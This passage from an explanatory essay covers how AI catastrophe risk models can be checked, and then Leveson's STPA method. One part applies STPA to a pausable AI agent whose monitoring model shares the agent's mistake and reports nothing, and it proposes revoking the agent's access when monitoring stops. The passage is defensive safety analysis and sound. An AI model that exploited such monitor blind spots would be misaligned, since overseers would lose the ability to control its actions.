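The reactor record eventually ruled out some very low estimates of core damage, but nobody wants to check estimates of AI catastrophe by waiting for catastrophes. Jackson and colleagues describe this as a basic problem of validation, because nobody can show that a risk model is right without the outcomes it is meant to help prevent.

Analysts can vary each input to see how much the result changes, and worry less about inputs that have little effect. This helps with a model that adds up many routes, because an error in a minor route barely changes the total. It helps less with a single chain, because if any one probability is half what it should be, the product is too.

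Jackson and colleagues also favour building several models with different assumptions. If the models disagree about the size of the risk but agree on which countermeasure would reduce it most, a decision-maker may not need to settle the disagreement. But agreement is weaker evidence if the models share assumptions or draw on the same experts, as with AI judges that share errors. AI risk analysts also can't weight their models by past accuracy, as weather forecasters can, because they have no record of AI catastrophes to compare predictions against.

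### Control instead of failure

Some safety engineers avoid these problems by not estimating probabilities. System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which Nancy Leveson developed at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, treats an accident as a loss of control instead of a chain of failures. Touzet and colleagues list it among the techniques that analysts could adapt for advanced AI.

The analyst first lists the losses to prevent and the hazardous states that could lead to them, then draws the people and machines that control the system, the actions they can take, and the information they get back. For each action, the analyst asks when it would be unsafe:

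- when nobody takes it although the situation requires it;
- when someone takes it although it creates a hazard;
- when it comes too early, too late or in the wrong order;
- when it stops too soon or lasts too long.

Finally, the analyst works out why someone might do this, including what they would have to believe. At Three Mile Island, the operators believed the cooling system was filling up. An analyst using STPA would have had to ask when cutting back the emergency pumps was dangerous, but might not have found the right answer.

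An analyst can ask the same questions about an AI agent that its developer can pause. Staff might pause it too late because the monitoring model made the same mistake as the agent and reported nothing unusual, or they might restart it before they understand what happened. The argument for testing Surry's two valves didn't depend on a failure rate, and an analyst who finds one of these failures can likewise recommend a remedy, such as automatically revoking the agent's access whenever monitoring stops, without knowing how often the failure would occur.

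STPA still depends on someone drawing the right diagram, and an analyst who leaves out a way for agents to communicate will miss what they could do with it. Because STPA gives no probabilities, the analyst also can't compare a system's risk with a regulator's limit or add up the risk from several hazards. At Surry, analysts using STPA could have found dangerous ways to respond to both small and large pipe breaks, but they could not have shown that the small ones added more to the risk. A developer who finds 20 unsafe actions and can fix only five of them this year still has to judge which are most likely.
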